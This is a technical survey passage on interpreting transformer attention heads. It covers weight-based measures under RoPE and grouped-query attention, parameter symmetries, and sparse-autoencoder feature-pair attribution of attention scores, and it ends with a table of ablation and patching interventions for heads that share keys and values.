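A label obtained by running a model depends on the text the analyst chose. In Urrutia and colleagues' tests, Gemma's heads looked symbolic or positional depending on the question. Computing the label from a head's weights requires no such choice. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, add that any set of inputs can miss some of a head's functions, and that running a model on enough text to find them all takes a lot of compute, or is impossible if the training data is not public.

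Many different weight matrices give exactly the same head, so a number computed from the weights may describe the coordinates that training happened to produce rather than the head itself.

### Many sets of weights for one head

Take a head without rotation and any invertible matrix $M$ of size $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{head}}$, and replace

$$W_K \to M\, W_K, \qquad W_Q \to M^{-\top}\, W_Q$$

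The QK circuit becomes $W_Q^\top M^{-1} M W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$, which leaves every score unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, $M$ has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, so 4,096 of the 98,304 degrees of freedom in a head's query and key weights have no effect. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that this share is $1/(2H)$ in a layer with $H$ heads of the usual size, or 1/24 here.

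With RoPE, the replacement has to preserve the scores at every offset. If the keys change by $M$ and the queries by $N$, this requires

$$N^\top R_\Delta^\top M = R_\Delta^\top \quad \text{for all } \Delta$$

Setting the offset to zero again gives $N = M^{-\top}$. Substituting this back gives $R_\Delta^\top M = M R_\Delta^\top$, so $M$ must commute with every rotation $R_\Delta$. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) works out which matrices do. Any block of $M$ that mixes two planes must be zero, because the planes rotate at different speeds. Within one plane, the invertible matrices that commute with rotations are rotations, possibly scaled.

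The keys in a plane can therefore turn by any angle and grow by any factor, as long as the queries in that plane turn by the same angle and shrink by the same factor. That leaves two free numbers per plane, or 128 for a 128-dimensional head, compared with 16,384 without RoPE. Some models, such as Pythia, leave some coordinates unrotated, and those coordinates can still mix with each other as freely as in GPT-2.

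In a GQA group, all query heads share one key matrix, so each has to undo the same $M$. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves this for rotations, and the same argument holds for other invertible matrices. With separate keys and no RoPE, a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 12 query heads and 2 KV heads, would have 196,608 free parameters in the choice of these matrices. Sharing keys reduces this to 32,768, and RoPE reduces it further to 256. The biases in Qwen2.5 have to change along with the matrices, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) explains.

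RoPE does not rotate the values, so any invertible change of value coordinates still leaves the model's output unchanged if every output matrix in the group undoes it. *GaugeQuant* (2026) prepares models for storage at lower precision by applying one such change, a rotation, per KV head.

A measurement says something about a head only if none of these changes affect it. For a head with RoPE:

| Measurement | Unaffected by the free changes? |
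|---|---|
| A single coordinate of a query, key or value | No |
| Size of $W_Q$ or of $W_K$ | No |
| Query length in one plane | No |
| Query length times key length in one plane | Yes |
| Ratio of two heads' query lengths in one plane | Only if they share a KV head |
| QK circuit at each offset, with its singular values and eigenvalues | Yes |
| OV circuit | Yes |
| Size of the gradient for $W_Q$ | No |

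The third row applies to the length profiles that Barbero and colleagues used. Doubling the keys and halving the queries in one plane changes both profiles but not what the head computes. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, limits this problem in practice because the total squared size of the weights, for a given product, is smallest when the query and key weights are equally large.

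The last row matters for methods that rank heads by gradient size. If $W_Q$ doubles and $W_K$ halves, the gradient for $W_Q$ halves and the gradient for $W_K$ doubles. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the ranking can therefore change even though the model's function has not. Ranking heads by the sum of each weight times its gradient avoids this.

### Predicting where a head attends

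Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much a head's QK circuit changes with the offset:

$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\big\| W_{QK}^{(\Delta)} - W_{QK}^{(0)} \big\|_F^2}{\big\| W_{QK}^{(0)} \big\|_F^2}$$

The offsets in $\mathcal{D}$ are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's context length. Suppose a head uses a single plane, where its two query directions are perpendicular and equally strong. Over offsets up to 2,048, $P$ is 2.03 if the plane turns by 1 radian per token, and 0.006 if it is the slowest plane of a 128-dimensional head at base 10,000. A low value indicates a head that works mainly in slow planes. If $P$ is zero, no score depends on position at the sampled offsets, whatever the input. A high value only shows that scores could depend on position, which is why Bento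 describes $P$ as a measure of capacity, not use.

Bento tested one role, induction. He scored every head on repeated random tokens and compared the ranking with $P$ in four models without biases. The last column of the table below converts his percentages into numbers of heads.

| Model | Heads | Rank correlation | Band that contains the ten strongest induction heads | Heads in that band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
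| SmolLM2-135M | 270 | −0.74 | Lowest 14% | 38 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | −0.71 | Lowest 7% | 49 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 768 | −0.55 | Lowest 17% | 131 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | −0.59 | Lowest 30% | 307 |

Induction heads do have low values of $P$, as expected of heads that match content at any distance. But an analyst would have to test about 300 heads in Mistral to be sure of finding all ten induction heads. Bento also didn't compare $P$ with any other predictor, not even the layer number, which should be somewhat predictive because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

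Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores can change $P$ without changing attention. Bento replies that weight decay discourages large components that do nothing. That argument doesn't cover attention sinks, because they do affect attention. A sink that depends on a slow plane enlarges the denominator and makes a head look more content-based than it otherwise would.

As a practical test, Bento used YaRN, which stretches RoPE to longer texts, on only the half of Mistral's heads with the highest $P$. Perplexity at 4,096 tokens was 130, compared with 163 when he changed all heads and 5.4 when he changed none. He did not try a random half, so the improvement over changing all heads may come from changing fewer heads.

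Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, did run such controls. They take the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$, divide its singular values by their sum to get shares $p_k$, and compute the effective rank:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 1.8. Yang and colleagues predict that heads with a low effective rank retrieve tokens from anywhere in the text, while those with a high effective rank attend to sinks and recent tokens. In grouped models, they average over each group.

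They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by hiding a passkey in 32,000 tokens of text and restricting more and more KV heads to the first 128 and last 256 tokens. Accuracy collapsed quickly when they started with the heads of lowest effective rank and hardly changed when they started with the highest. A random order gave results in between. On LongBench, a set of 21 long-text tasks, models with half of their KV heads restricted kept 96.5% of their normal performance on average, and random or reversed choices did worse. Depth cannot explain this result, because the method selects groups within each layer. The result is better evidence than Bento's that something about a head's role can be inferred from its weights, though the roles are broad. Leaving out the rotation seems to matter little here, since a version that includes RoPE ranks the heads almost identically.

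Chen and Yan (2024), in *What Rotary Position Embedding Can Tell Us*, look at individual planes. Two rows of the query matrix produce the query's two coordinates in a plane. If the rows are parallel, the query lies on the same line in that plane for every token. If the same is true of the keys, the plane favours a fixed offset. Chen and Yan therefore use the absolute cosine of the angle between the two rows to find planes that respond more to position than to content. In the eight models they examined, the average cosine drops after about three layers, stays low, and rises slightly in the last layer.

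They also compared heads in the first layer of Llama 2 7B. The head with the highest average cosine (0.54) attended mostly to prepositions, articles and special tokens, while the head with the lowest (0.24) attended to all the words of a phrase. They conclude from this that near-parallel rows handle basic syntax and near-perpendicular rows handle meaning. The evidence for individual heads consists of attention diagrams for a few short questions.

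The cosine can also change when the head does not. Two perpendicular rows of lengths 3 and 1 have a cosine of 0. Rotating the queries and keys in that plane together by 45 degrees leaves the head unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.8. A cosine near 1 shows that the queries lie close to a line, but a cosine near 0 does not rule it out. The ratio of the plane's two singular values would be a safer measure, since it is 3 in both cases. Even when the ratio is high, vectors can point in either direction along the line. If some tokens have keys pointing one way and others the opposite way, the plane will raise the first group's attention scores at the preferred offset and lower the second group's.

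### Rotation in the weights of previous-token heads

The QK circuit of a rotary head consists of a cosine matrix $C_m$ and a sine matrix $S_m$ for each plane. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* measures the share of the sine part:

$$F = \frac{\sum_m \|S_m\|_F^2}{\sum_m \big(\|C_m\|_F^2 + \|S_m\|_F^2\big)}$$

Random weights give $F = 0.5$. If the queries and keys of a single plane have fixed directions, $F = \sin^2\varphi$, which is 0.71 for the one-plane previous-token head with phase $\varphi = -1$.

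Across heads, $F$ correlates with how much a head attends to the previous token, at +0.53 in Pythia-410m, +0.42 in Pythia-1.4B and +0.50 in Llama 3 8B. As a control, the paper applied the same calculation to three models that add position vectors to the input, pairing their coordinates as if they used RoPE. The correlations were −0.14 in GPT-2, −0.06 in OPT-1.3B and −0.09 in GPT-Neo-1.3B, none distinguishable from zero.

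A second measure uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ of the plain product:

$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}$$

$D$ is zero if the matrix only stretches or flips directions, and grows as the matrix rotates them into one another. In the three RoPE models, the five strongest previous-token heads rank high on $D$, with medians at the 79th to 89th percentile. In the three models with position vectors, the five strongest rank low, with medians at the 14th to 23rd percentile. This is because a head in these models can find the previous token by matching neighbouring position vectors, which resembles matching content.

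Previous-token heads in RoPE models stay about as rotational as random matrices, at about 0.61, while training lowers the median head to between 0.40 and 0.45. In checkpoints of two Pythia models, previous-token heads acquire their high rank at the same time as their behaviour. Earlier in training, the measures could not identify which head would become a previous-token head.

Partly and fully rotated models also differ in what makes $D$ informative. In all three RoPE models, $D$ predicts previous-token behaviour beyond what simple asymmetry of the matrix does. In Llama, where RoPE rotates every coordinate, this extra correlation is 0.33. It vanishes after controlling for the average frequency of the sine part, but controlling for $F$ leaves it at 0.32. In Pythia-410m, which rotates a quarter of each head, controlling for frequency does not change the correlation, and $F$ accounts for most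 of the reduction. The paper's explanation is that all directional information in Llama is rotary by construction, so heads differ in where that information sits in the frequency range. Llama is the only fully rotated model in the comparison, and it also differs from Pythia in its normalisation and its shared keys.

Editing the weights gives more direct evidence. For every head in the three RoPE models, the paper set the sine part to zero and measured the loss on repeated random sequences. In each model, editing one of the two strongest previous-token heads increased the loss the most. In Llama, that head was L14H26, and the loss rose from 0.30 to 0.91. Cheng and colleagues had identified this head from its attention on long texts.

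### Heads in a group are not separate samples

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, but a correlation across them is based on fewer than 1,024 independent observations. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream and train together, and heads in the same group also share a key matrix, which is half of each head's QK circuit. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* reports that 55% to 79% of the variance in Llama lies between groups of four heads. If heads were assigned to groups at random, the group averages would account for only about a quarter of the variance.

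A design effect is the factor by which dependence between heads increases the variance of an estimate. Dividing the number of heads by it gives the number of independent heads that would be equally informative. The paper reports design effects of 3.6 to 6.9 for heads that share a layer, so 1,024 heads are as informative as 148 to 284 independent ones, and correct confidence intervals are 1.9 to 2.6 times as wide as those from the usual formula.

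Bento's p-values, all below $10^{-40}$, overstate the evidence, because three of his four models share keys between heads and he reports no correction for dependence. It is more convincing that the correlation appears in all four models.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* computes its intervals by resampling whole layers, and for its main comparison it counts models instead of heads. With three RoPE models and four others, a perfect separation would occur by chance with probability 1/35 (0.029), which is the strongest result seven models can give. The paper acknowledges that this only partly deals with dependence within groups. Averaging each measure over a group before computing correlations would be a simple further check.

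### Reading what a head writes

The OV circuit avoids two of these difficulties, since neither RoPE nor a change of value coordinates affects it. Elhelo and Geva start from Elhage and colleagues' token table, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$. They compile lists of token pairs for 20 relations, such as France and Paris for "country to capital". A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the tokens the head promotes most when it attends to the first. They count a head as implementing the relation if its score is at least 15%.

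The scores were checked against the tokens each head actually promoted on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, where groups of heads share keys and values, the two measures correlated at 0.85 for a country's capital, but only at 0.49 for a company's products and 0.36 for a word's last letter.

They also removed the highest-scoring heads. In Pythia 12B, which has separate keys and values, this cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. In the Llama 3.1 models, the drops were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in the random and control tests.

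In these grouped models, heads in the same group often implement the same relation, or one head promotes the tokens that another suppresses. Sharing values makes this likely because all heads in a group carry the same features of the attended token. If one head's output matrix is the negative of another's, it suppresses exactly what the other promotes. Elhelo and Geva did not compare Llama with an otherwise identical model without sharing. Four heads in one group may also have the same label because their shared value matrix happens to carry the relation well.

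The method covers only operations that pairs of single tokens can express, and it finds few of them in early layers. It also omits the value and output biases. Because it leaves out the QK circuit, it doesn't show when a head would attend to the relevant token.

### What the weight product leaves out

Biases matter more under RoPE than without it. With biases, the score before scaling is

$$\big(W_Q x_i + b_Q\big)^\top R_\Delta^\top \big(W_K x_j + b_K\big)$$

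One of the four terms in the attention score, $b_Q^\top R_\Delta^\top b_K$, depends only on the offset. It is the only purely positional term a rotary head can have, and the weight product omits it. Weight-only measures could therefore misclassify the Qwen2.5 heads whose biases, according to Cheng and colleagues, make them positional. To include all four terms in the product, the analyst can append a constant 1 to every stream vector and the bias as an extra column to each matrix, but must then decide how heavily to weight the constant relative to the rest of the stream.

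The normalisation before each layer divides the stream by its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* folds these gains into the query and key matrices. Yang and colleagues' algorithm leaves the gains out, so a coordinate that the gain shrinks almost to zero counts as much as any other.

Some models, including Qwen3, also normalise each query and key inside the head before rotating it. With $G_Q$ and $G_K$ for the learned gains and $\mathrm{rms}$ for the root mean square of a vector's coordinates, the score before scaling is

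$$\frac{(G_Q\, q_i)^\top R_\Delta^\top\, (G_K\, k_j)}{\mathrm{rms}(q_i)\,\mathrm{rms}(k_j)}$$

The gains can again be folded into the matrices, but the divisors depend on the tokens. Dividing by the query's size makes the whole pattern sharper or flatter. Dividing by the key's size can change which token gets the most attention, because a long key no longer gives a token an advantage. Doubling $W_K$ has no effect on such a head, so the size of its QK product is meaningless. Effective rank and Bento's $P$ do not depend on overall size, but they still ignore the divisors. This may not matter much, since Yang and colleagues' ranking outperformed random choices on models including Qwen3-8B.

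The hardest gap to fill concerns the inputs. Measures such as $\|W_{QK}\|_F$ treat all directions of the stream as equally common. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $x x^\top$ over real stream vectors, and the two positions are independent, the average squared score at a given offset is

$$\big\| \Sigma^{1/2}\, W_{QK}^{(\Delta)}\, \Sigma^{1/2} \big\|_F^2$$

before scaling. This equals the squared size of the circuit only if the stream varies equally in all directions, which it does not. The queries of Llama's L14H26, for instance, lie almost entirely along one direction, although the weights allow many more. An analyst can estimate $\Sigma$ from text, but then has to choose a dataset after all.

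### Parts of a model in isolation

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, make a more general objection. They study bounded Dyck grammars, whose strings are correctly nested brackets of several types, up to a maximum depth. They prove that a two-layer transformer does not need a head that attends to the most recent open bracket, although that would be the natural solution. Roughly, the contributions of each matched pair of brackets only need to cancel out in the second layer. Even uniform attention can meet this condition, and models they forced to attend uniformly still reached over 99% accuracy.

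Ordinary training also produced varied solutions. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points and measured the squared difference between their attention patterns on one string. The average difference was about 2.2, close to the 2.85 for random patterns, although all models were at least 97% accurate. When the first layer could pass on only a bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. Much of the variety therefore depends on how freely earlier layers can represent the input.

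One result applies to a large transformer with random weights. For any one of its matrices, there are very likely two ways to set some of the model's weights to zero so that each pruned model closely approximates a different smaller transformer, while the chosen matrix is identical in both. An analyst who inspected only that matrix could not tell the two pruned models apart.

In the proof, some layers pass their input through unchanged, so the chosen matrix may belong to a layer that does nothing useful. The theorem therefore shows that one matrix does not determine what the whole model does, but not that the QK and OV circuits misdescribe the head's own computation. For a single head without rotation, *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives a procedure for recovering both circuits from the head's outputs on chosen inputs.

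Wen and colleagues add that their results do not contradict work that traces whole circuits in a particular model, and that interpretable patterns can still emerge. Pythia-1B's bracket-matching head is an example. But two heads with identical circuits can play different roles if later layers use one head's output and ignore the other's.

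## Explaining a head's attention through features

A head's weights give a score for any two residual stream vectors, but they do not show which vectors occur in real text or what those vectors represent. Sparse dictionary methods help with both. The most common one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by looking at the text where it is active. An attention score then splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query token and one at the key token.

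### Dividing a score among pairs of features

Write $d_a$ for the direction of feature $a$ and $z_a(i)$ for its activation at position $i$. The SAE gives

$$x_i = \sum_a z_a(i)\, d_a + \mu + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\mu$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part that the SAE fails to reproduce. Substituting this into the score of a rotary head at both positions gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{a,\,c} z_a(i)\, z_c(j)\; T_{ac}(\Delta) \;+\; \text{terms with } \mu \text{ or } \varepsilon, \qquad T_{ac}(\Delta) = d_a^\top\, W_{QK}^{(\Delta)}\, d_c$$

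For a given pair of tokens, the offset $\Delta$ is a single number, so $W_{QK}^{(\Delta)}$ is a fixed matrix. Multiplying out the two sums gives terms that add up exactly to the score. This remains true with normalisation, because each token's divisor is a known number once the model has run.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call the method QK attribution. They derive it for heads without rotation. In a footnote, they add that RoPE makes the map from stream to score depend on position, and that the method should extend to all common attention designs. The formula above is that extension for RoPE. The offset remains in every entry, since

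$$T_{ac}(\Delta) = \sum_m |q_{a,m}|\,|k_{c,m}|\cos(\theta_m\Delta + \varphi_{ac,m})$$

where $q_{a,m}$ and $k_{c,m}$ are the query and key that the two features would produce on their own in plane $m$. A table for two tokens that are three positions apart is therefore a table for offset 3 only.

### A feature pair that changes sign

Suppose a head has one plane that turns by 1 radian per token and another that turns by 0.001 radians. The query token has the features "first name" (activation 2) and "personal letter" (activation 1). The key token has the features "title", as in "Aunt" (activation 3), and "family" (activation 2).

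In the fast plane, "first name" produces a query of length 1 at angle 0, "personal letter" a query of length 0.5 at angle 2, and "title" a key of length 1 at angle 1. In the slow plane, "personal letter" produces a query and "family" a key, both of length 1 at angle 0. All other query and key parts are zero. The pair "first name" and "title" contributes $2 \times 3 \times \cos(\Delta - 1)$ to the unscaled score. The table leaves out the constant and error terms.

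| Query feature | Key feature | Offset 1 | Offset 4 | Rotation left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Title | 6.00 | −5.94 | 3.24 |
| First name | Family | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal letter | Title | −0.62 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Personal letter | Family | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Total | | 7.38 | −3.51 | 6.05 |

With the same features and activations, the pair "first name" and "title" raises attention at offset 1 and lowers it at offset 4, so the description "first names attend to titles" would be wrong at offset 4. The plain product of the query and key matrices gives 3.24 for this pair, which is wrong at both offsets.

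Plotting $T_{ac}$ against the offset shows whether a pair is sensitive to position. One head can contain both positional and content-based pairs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) plot similar curves for pairs of weight components in a small rotary model. Some change strongly with the offset, and others hardly change.

Rotation also makes it harder to explain why a head attends to one token and not another. Two key tokens have different offsets from the query, so the analyst needs two tables to compare their scores. If the same title appeared one token back and four tokens back with the same activations, the whole difference of 10.9 in score would come from position. Even without rotation, Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the negative contributions that keep a head from attending to other tokens.

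The terms with $\mu$ also matter because, like the biases of a rotary head, they contribute an amount that varies with the offset and so does not cancel in the softmax. In a positional head, these terms could supply most of the score, and a ranked list of feature pairs would then omit the main reason for the head's attention.

### Finding the pairs that matter

An SAE can have millions of features, but only the active ones contribute to a score. If 50 features are active at each token, the table has 2,500 entries, and a few of them may be enough to explain the score. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined one path into the query of a name-mover head in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other. Over 100 prompts, eight feature pairs explained 62% of the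 variance in the scores, while all the entries involving an error term explained about 15%.

Looking for large values of $T_{ac}$ without running the model is less reliable. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats these values as potentials, which affect attention only when both features are active. According to *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a large value may be irrelevant because the features usually have small activations or because they never occur in the same text in the right order. Under RoPE, the features may also never occur at the offset where the value is large.

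The same work trained separate query and key dictionaries on three layers of GPT-2 Small, along with a mask to remove query-key feature pairs that were not needed to reproduce the attention patterns. The mask removed over 99.9% of roughly 69 million pairs in each layer, and the remaining pairs still reproduced the patterns well. Many of those 69 million pairs involved features that never became active, so the percentage overstates how selective the heads are. One frequently active query feature made several heads attend to the first token, which suggests that features, not just biases, can cause a head to attend to its attention sink.

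*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns such terms into rules. A rule might raise the probability of an output feature if one feature occurred earlier and another is active now. For a rotary head, the rule would also need a range of offsets.

Kamath and colleagues tested feature pairs by intervention in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In the heads that carry the name forward, an important key feature was "name of an aunt or uncle". When they reduced this feature only where those heads' QK circuits read it, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

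The intervention required changing 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough, probably because later heads had been compensating. With "Aunt Mary Sue", they found two independent reasons for the same attention: a "Mary" feature matched "token after Mary", and an aunt-or-uncle feature matched its counterpart. Other feature pairs also contributed, so quoting only the top pair would misdescribe the head even on this prompt.

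In the heads that attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt", the main pair of features was a first-name feature and a title feature, as in the worked example. If a text contains several titles, the name should attend to the nearest one. Kamath and colleagues leave the effect of position to future work.

### HeadVis and the rhyming head

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that combines tables for single prompts with a view of what a head does across ordinary text, which the tables alone do not show. The tool plots all heads by measures such as an induction score and shows text on which a chosen head attends strongly. It also uses principal component analysis (PCA) to project the head's queries, keys and outputs onto the few directions in which they vary most. For any query and key token, it lists the feature pairs that contribute to the attention score and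 the features that the OV circuit reads and writes. The features come from a dictionary of 10 million.

One head in Haiku looked like an ordinary induction head until Luger and colleagues examined a poem. At the end of the word "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The top feature pair combined a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break and raised its probability, as in literal induction. The head differs from a literal induction head only in its QK circuit, which matches by sound.

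Another head was harder to explain. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to a country when one of them did not, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's matrices create this preference. Countries and their own cities are similar in the residual stream, with a mean cosine of +0.17, but the country's query has a mean cosine of −0.47 with those cities' keys and close to zero with the keys of cities elsewhere.

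This rule explained little of what the head did in ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". The feature table showed a Zambia feature at "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The tokens alone would not have shown this connection, but Luger and colleagues say they still only partly understand the head.

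Luger and colleagues do not discuss rotation. Each of their feature tables covers one pair of tokens, so in a rotary model each table would apply to one offset. This matters little for a behaviour that always spans the same distance, but it matters for rhyming, because the distance between rhyming lines varies. The public release contains the interface but not the code that computes attributions, so anyone who connects a rotary model has to include the rotation in their own code. PCA should use the queries and keys from before the rotation, because otherwise the clusters may reflect token positions instead of what the head matches.

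### Explaining heads through singular vectors

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, take directions from the head itself, which avoids training a dictionary. They apply singular value decomposition to the plain product, $W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_r \lambda_r\, q_r k_r^\top$, so that the unscaled score becomes

$$\sum_r \lambda_r\, (q_r^\top x_i)(k_r^\top x_j)$$

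Each query direction interacts with exactly one key direction, and a 64-dimensional head has at most 64 such pairs. The same decomposition of the OV circuit gives value directions, which determine what the head reads from the attended token.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of the top three directions of each type in every head of Llama 3.2-1B, based on text that activated the direction. An automatic test then measured how well each explanation predicted which other texts would activate the direction. The F1 score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.143 for random ones. The table shows some results for head 25 in layer 11, with shortened explanations.

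| Direction | Explanation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | "from" followed by a place | 0.85 |
| Key 1 | "Inc", file extensions, abbreviations of places | 0.67 |
| Query 2 | Festivals, particularly Christmas | 0.96 |
| Key 2 | Months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| Value 1 | Christmas and related holidays | 0.93 |
| Value 2 | Pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that one head can have several interpretations. An analyst who named the head after its holiday behaviour would miss its response to places.

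High scores alone are weak support for this conclusion because, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge, automatic methods can produce plausible explanations even for random directions. Many of the singular vectors also scored zero, and one vector may mix several meanings. There is better evidence for the holiday pair from an intervention. Setting $\lambda_2$ to zero weakened attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", so this pair affects what the head attends to.

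The formula also leaves out rotation, although Llama 3.2-1B uses RoPE. At nonzero offsets, $q_r$ can interact with key directions other than $k_r$, so the one-to-one pairing holds only approximately, and only for directions that lie mainly in slowly rotating planes. A pair that matches holiday words across a text may use such directions.

Singular vectors must be orthogonal, even when the meaningful directions are not. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for small subspaces in which queries and keys match on an interpretable property, such as a semantic category.

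### Heads with several functions

A head is polysemantic if it has several unrelated functions. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues estimated how common this is by inspecting all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention layer, found the ten features most closely tied to each head's part of that output, and judged whether the ten were related. Only 14 heads seemed to have a single function, which suggests that about 90% have at least two.

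Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits and to complete web addresses, and they checked this without using features. On both tasks, removing the head increased the loss more than removing any other head in its layer, so its two functions were not an artefact of the SAE.

The 90% figure is still rough. Kissane and colleagues point out that ten features are few and that their ranking is imperfect, so one prominent role may hide others. They therefore regard ten related features as only weak evidence that a head has a single role. They also warn that they may have missed patterns at some levels of abstraction, which would make a head with one general function appear to have many. Their study explains what heads write but not what determines where most of them attend.

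Later work with QK attribution shows how hard this judgment can be. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Haiku that earlier research had linked to answering multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, the head also helped with sentiment labels and dialogue, using different features each time. Yet the key matrix maps the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, although they are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues therefore think the head probably has one general function, finding content the model is about to repeat, but they have not tested this across many examples.

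An early head in Haiku, which earlier work had linked to measuring line width, is a clearer case of polysemanticity. It attends from a line break to an earlier line break, between the parts of a long word, and from "776" back to "1" in "1776". PCA separated these three behaviours in the queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a source of hypotheses, and suggest that replacing the head with three simpler heads that together reproduce its output would be a stronger test.

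Identifying a head's functions is not enough to describe them fully. The feature tables suggested that the year behaviour covered 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

### Functions spread over several heads

The opposite problem is that several heads may share one function. Bushnaq and colleagues studied this in a four-layer rotary model with 67 million parameters and separate keys for each head. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, training the pieces so that only a few are necessary on any input. They split the matrices of all heads in a layer together, so one piece can span several heads.

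In layer 1, counting from zero, one query piece and one key piece are necessary on almost every token. In several heads, they interact most strongly at small offsets. The layer's clearest previous-token head gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and other heads also attend to that token. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query pieces had almost no effect on average attention. These heads therefore depend on the same direction in the residual stream.

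The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks. This pair reaches a few tokens back in some heads and many tokens back in another. By contrast, a query piece for verbs such as "is" interacts with a key piece for "it" mainly in one head, with a small contribution from a second.

This is good evidence that previous-token attention involves several heads, but each head could still be understood on its own. Anthropic's researchers are looking for attention superposition, a stronger condition in which a function becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, mentions a toy model that shows it. Luger and colleagues suspect that it occurs in real language models but know of no confirmed example.

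Heads with the same label can also specialize in different cases. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mostly attends only when at least two tokens match, while head 5.5 needs only one. When they changed real text so that only one token matched, head 5.1's average attention to the token after the earlier match fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Researchers who removed one head and saw little effect might wrongly conclude that the two were interchangeable.

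### Features in a group of heads

Heads that share keys and values have the same features available on both sides. Feature $c$ produces the key $W_K^{(g)} d_c$ for the whole group, so a table entry for head $h$ is

$$T_{ac}^{(h)}(\Delta) = \big(W_Q^{(h)} d_a\big)^\top R_\Delta^\top \big(W_K^{(g)} d_c\big)$$

Any difference between two heads' tables for the same tokens must therefore come from their query matrices, and any difference in their outputs given the same attention must come from their output matrices. Both conclusions follow from the equations rather than from experiments.

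The heads in a group share a key matrix, so none of them can tell apart two features that the matrix merges, as in the head that finds content to repeat. An analyst should therefore check whether a key feature that looks general is general for the whole group before treating it as a sign of one head's function.

Kamath and colleagues found heads in Haiku that attend from "yellow" to "banana" because the two match, and others that attend from "red" to "banana" because the two do not match. Two heads in one group could also differ in this way, because they can give the same key feature opposite signs even though they share keys.

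Singular-vector explanations should also overlap within a group. In Llama 3.2-1B, four query heads share each KV head. If the matrices have full rank, the 64 key directions of each of the four heads span the same 64-dimensional subspace, though the query matrices determine which directions come first. If the four heads have similar key labels, the shared key matrix may therefore be the reason. Comparing how often labels agree within groups with how often they agree between groups in the same layer would show how much the sharing matters.

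## Ablating and patching heads that share keys and values

Ablation and activation patching can test whether the model depends on a head, which a table of features cannot do even if it explains why the head attends to a token. When heads share keys and values, changing one head's query or output directly affects only that head, while changing a key or value affects every head that shares it.

### Four interventions

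| Intervention | Query heads it changes directly | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace one head's output | One | Does the model need what this head writes? |
| Replace one head's query | One | Does the current token determine where this head attends? |
| Replace a shared key | The whole group | Does this information at the attended token attract the group's attention? |
| Replace a shared value | The whole group | Does the group pass on this information from the attended token? |

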